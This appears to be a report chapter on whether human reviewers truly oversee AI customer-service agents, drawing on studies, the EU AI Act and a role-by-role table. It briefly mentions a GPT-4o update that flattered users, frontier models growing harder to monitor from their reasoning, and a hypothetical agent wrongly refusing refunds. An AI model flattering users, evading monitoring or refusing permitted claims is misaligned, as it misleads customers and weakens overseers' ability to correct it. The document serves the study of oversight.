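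People may not realise that they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents that wrote code, some of it with defects that caused no visible failure. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed those defects, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A manager therefore cannot judge a reviewer by how confident she is or how many checks she runs.

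Seeing the AI's answer can also distort an expert's judgement. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
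|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. We cannot use the experiment to predict error rates in a hospital, because the suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often. But it does show why reviewers should not see a model judge's verdict before forming their own.

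Checking works better in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of its responses. The researchers concluded that cardiologists usually spotted such details, and that pairing them with AMIE led to fewer errors overall. These doctors were assessing cases in their own field. A contractor who checks a refund decision without the order history is much less able to spot mistakes.

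A clearer display can help only to a limited extent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check an agent's work. Participants given a standard, wordy list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. Designs that focused on the steps gave participants useful context but could also make them trust the agent too much.

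Reviewers also get little help from users. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 English-language chatbot conversations. In the vast majority of those that went wrong, the user gave no open sign of a problem. The exact share may differ for today's agents, because the conversations came from older models and an AI did the labelling. But a company that relies on complaints to find its agent's mistakes will probably miss most of them.

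Much less is known about the people who review what AI monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) found no published test of how reliably these reviewers catch problems. At one AI developer, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and only about 50 reach a person. At that rate, one in 2,000, reviewers at the kettle shop would see about five flags a month. The software may be right to dismiss the rest, but outsiders have no evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee from their visible reasoning.

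Even perfect reviewers would catch some mistakes too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they act. The argument is most convincing for actions that nobody can undo. A shop can reasonably rely on later review for refunds, as long as it finds the affected customers and pays them.

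### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has turned some of these conditions into legal duties. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
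- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

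The two articles cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. However, Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 does not mention understanding a system's inputs, which at the kettle shop would include the conflicting documents that the search retrieved. The Act also contains little about overseers' intentions, and neither article requires a firm to keep overseers independent of sales targets.

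These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but EU legislators amended the Act that summer. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties for eight listed areas of use now begin on 2 December 2027, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight duties. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time.

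Most customer-service agents will remain outside Articles 14 and 26 even then, because the duties depend on what a system is for. The Act lists particular uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Explaining a returns policy or tracking a parcel is not a listed use, even if the agent misleads many people.

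Adding a function can bring an agent under the rules. A bank's agent that answers questions about loans is probably outside them, but is likely to be covered if it also assesses whether a customer is creditworthy. A recruitment chatbot may answer job-seekers' questions without being high-risk, but filtering their applications is a listed high-risk use. A firm that repurposes a bought-in system for a high-risk use also takes on the developer's duties, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

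Article 50 already covers ordinary customer-service agents. Since 2 August 2026, it has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure may prompt a customer to ask for a human representative, but it does not give anyone at the firm the power to stop the agent.

### Quality control and oversight

Firms often call any human checking "oversight", including work meant to protect their own service. That work is better called *quality control*. Oversight also includes the ability to stop or change the system when doing so goes against the firm's immediate interest. Sterz and colleagues similarly hold that monitoring a system's performance or making engineering decisions is not in itself human oversight, even if the same person also oversees the system.

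If the kettle shop's agent paid some refunds twice, the finance department would complain and somebody would quickly fix the fault. But when the agent wrongly refuses 600 refunds a month, averaging $40 each, the shop keeps $24,000. A reviewer may find both faults in the same way, but correcting the second costs the shop money.

Over the long run, wrong refusals often drive customers away, so good quality control would stop them anyway. But customers who believe the refusal was correct may keep shopping there, and the shop may never be able to measure how many customers it lost. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised to let its testers' judgement block a release even when the measurements look good, which moved their work closer to oversight.

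A simple way to check for oversight is to ask when somebody last stopped or restricted the agent at a cost to the firm, and who made the decision. If this has never happened, the agent may have had no serious fault, or nobody may have had the authority to act.

Authority to stop the agent is of little use without enough representatives to take over. Suppose the shop's operations lead discovers the wrong refusals at a busy time and sends every refund conversation to a person until the agent is fixed. Of 3,000 conversations in the hour, 60 concern refunds, and the agent would normally have kept about 48 of them. At ten minutes each, those 48 add eight hours of work, which raises the load from 100 busy representatives to 108. A team of 110 could still keep up, though the average wait would rise from 14 seconds to about four minutes. A team of 105 would fall further behind every minute, so cutting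 those five jobs to save money would also make it much harder to stop the agent.

### The verdict on each role

The table applies the test to the jobs as employers and workers describe them. It leaves out intentions because they depend on the person doing the job. Individual firms may do better or worse than it suggests.

| Role | Power over the agent | Access to the facts | Attention and time to act | Independence from targets | Verdict |
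|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation designer | Can rewrite instructions, but may not be able to switch the agent off | Transcripts and summary figures | Varied work, but usually acts after customers have had wrong answers | Weak at Intercom, where the designer also joins sales calls | Quality control |
| Knowledge editor | Reference material only | Knows the policies, but not what happened to each customer | Can correct a document quickly once someone reports it | Unclear | Quality control |
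| Quality reviewer on staff | Scores, sometimes prompts and documents | Good, if the firm provides payment records | Can pause and check, but faults are rare and easy to miss | Depends on the reviewer's manager | Quality control that can supply evidence for oversight |
| Quality reviewer on contract | Ratings only | Often lacks the firm's policies and records | May never learn whether anyone acted | Weak, because the client can end the contract | Evidence only |
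| Representative | None, except over one customer's case | Sees that customer's account | About 15 seconds between calls in Manila | Weak under targets for handling time | Help for one customer |
| Live monitor | One conversation | Sees the conversation, perhaps little else | Must act within seconds or minutes | Unclear | Oversight of single conversations at best |
| Safety investigator | Can act on users' accounts and suggest changes to the model | Sees messages, but little of the user's life | Depends on how soon a case arrives | In dispute at OpenAI | Oversight of users more than of the AI |
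| Engineer | Nearly complete | Sees the whole system, but may not know the client's business | Can act within minutes if on call | Weak, because engineers check their own work | Enough power for oversight, but too little independence |
| Operations lead | Directs repairs and decides what the agent must not answer | Combines reports from the other staff | Limited if the job gets only five to ten hours a week | Weak if managers judge the lead on containment | Closest to oversight, if the lead can also stop the agent |

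No role passes every part of the test. Presto's remote helpers are not in the table because they mostly did the work themselves instead of supervising a machine.

Safety investigators are unusual among the roles in the table because they can ban a dangerous user, but a ban does not correct a chatbot that responds badly to the next one. The Tumbler Ridge case shows why it matters who has the final say on calling the police.

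Firms could improve several of the weak entries by rearranging the work, without hiring many people. The kettle shop could give its operations lead written authority to withdraw the agent from any topic, day or night, and judge the lead on how quickly staff find and correct faults. The lead would need a deputy for nights and holidays. A manager who wanted to restart the agent before a fault was fixed would have to record the reason, and someone outside the customer-service department should read those records. The shop should also rehearse a stop at a quiet hour, because otherwise staff may not find out that the switch doesn't work until they need it.
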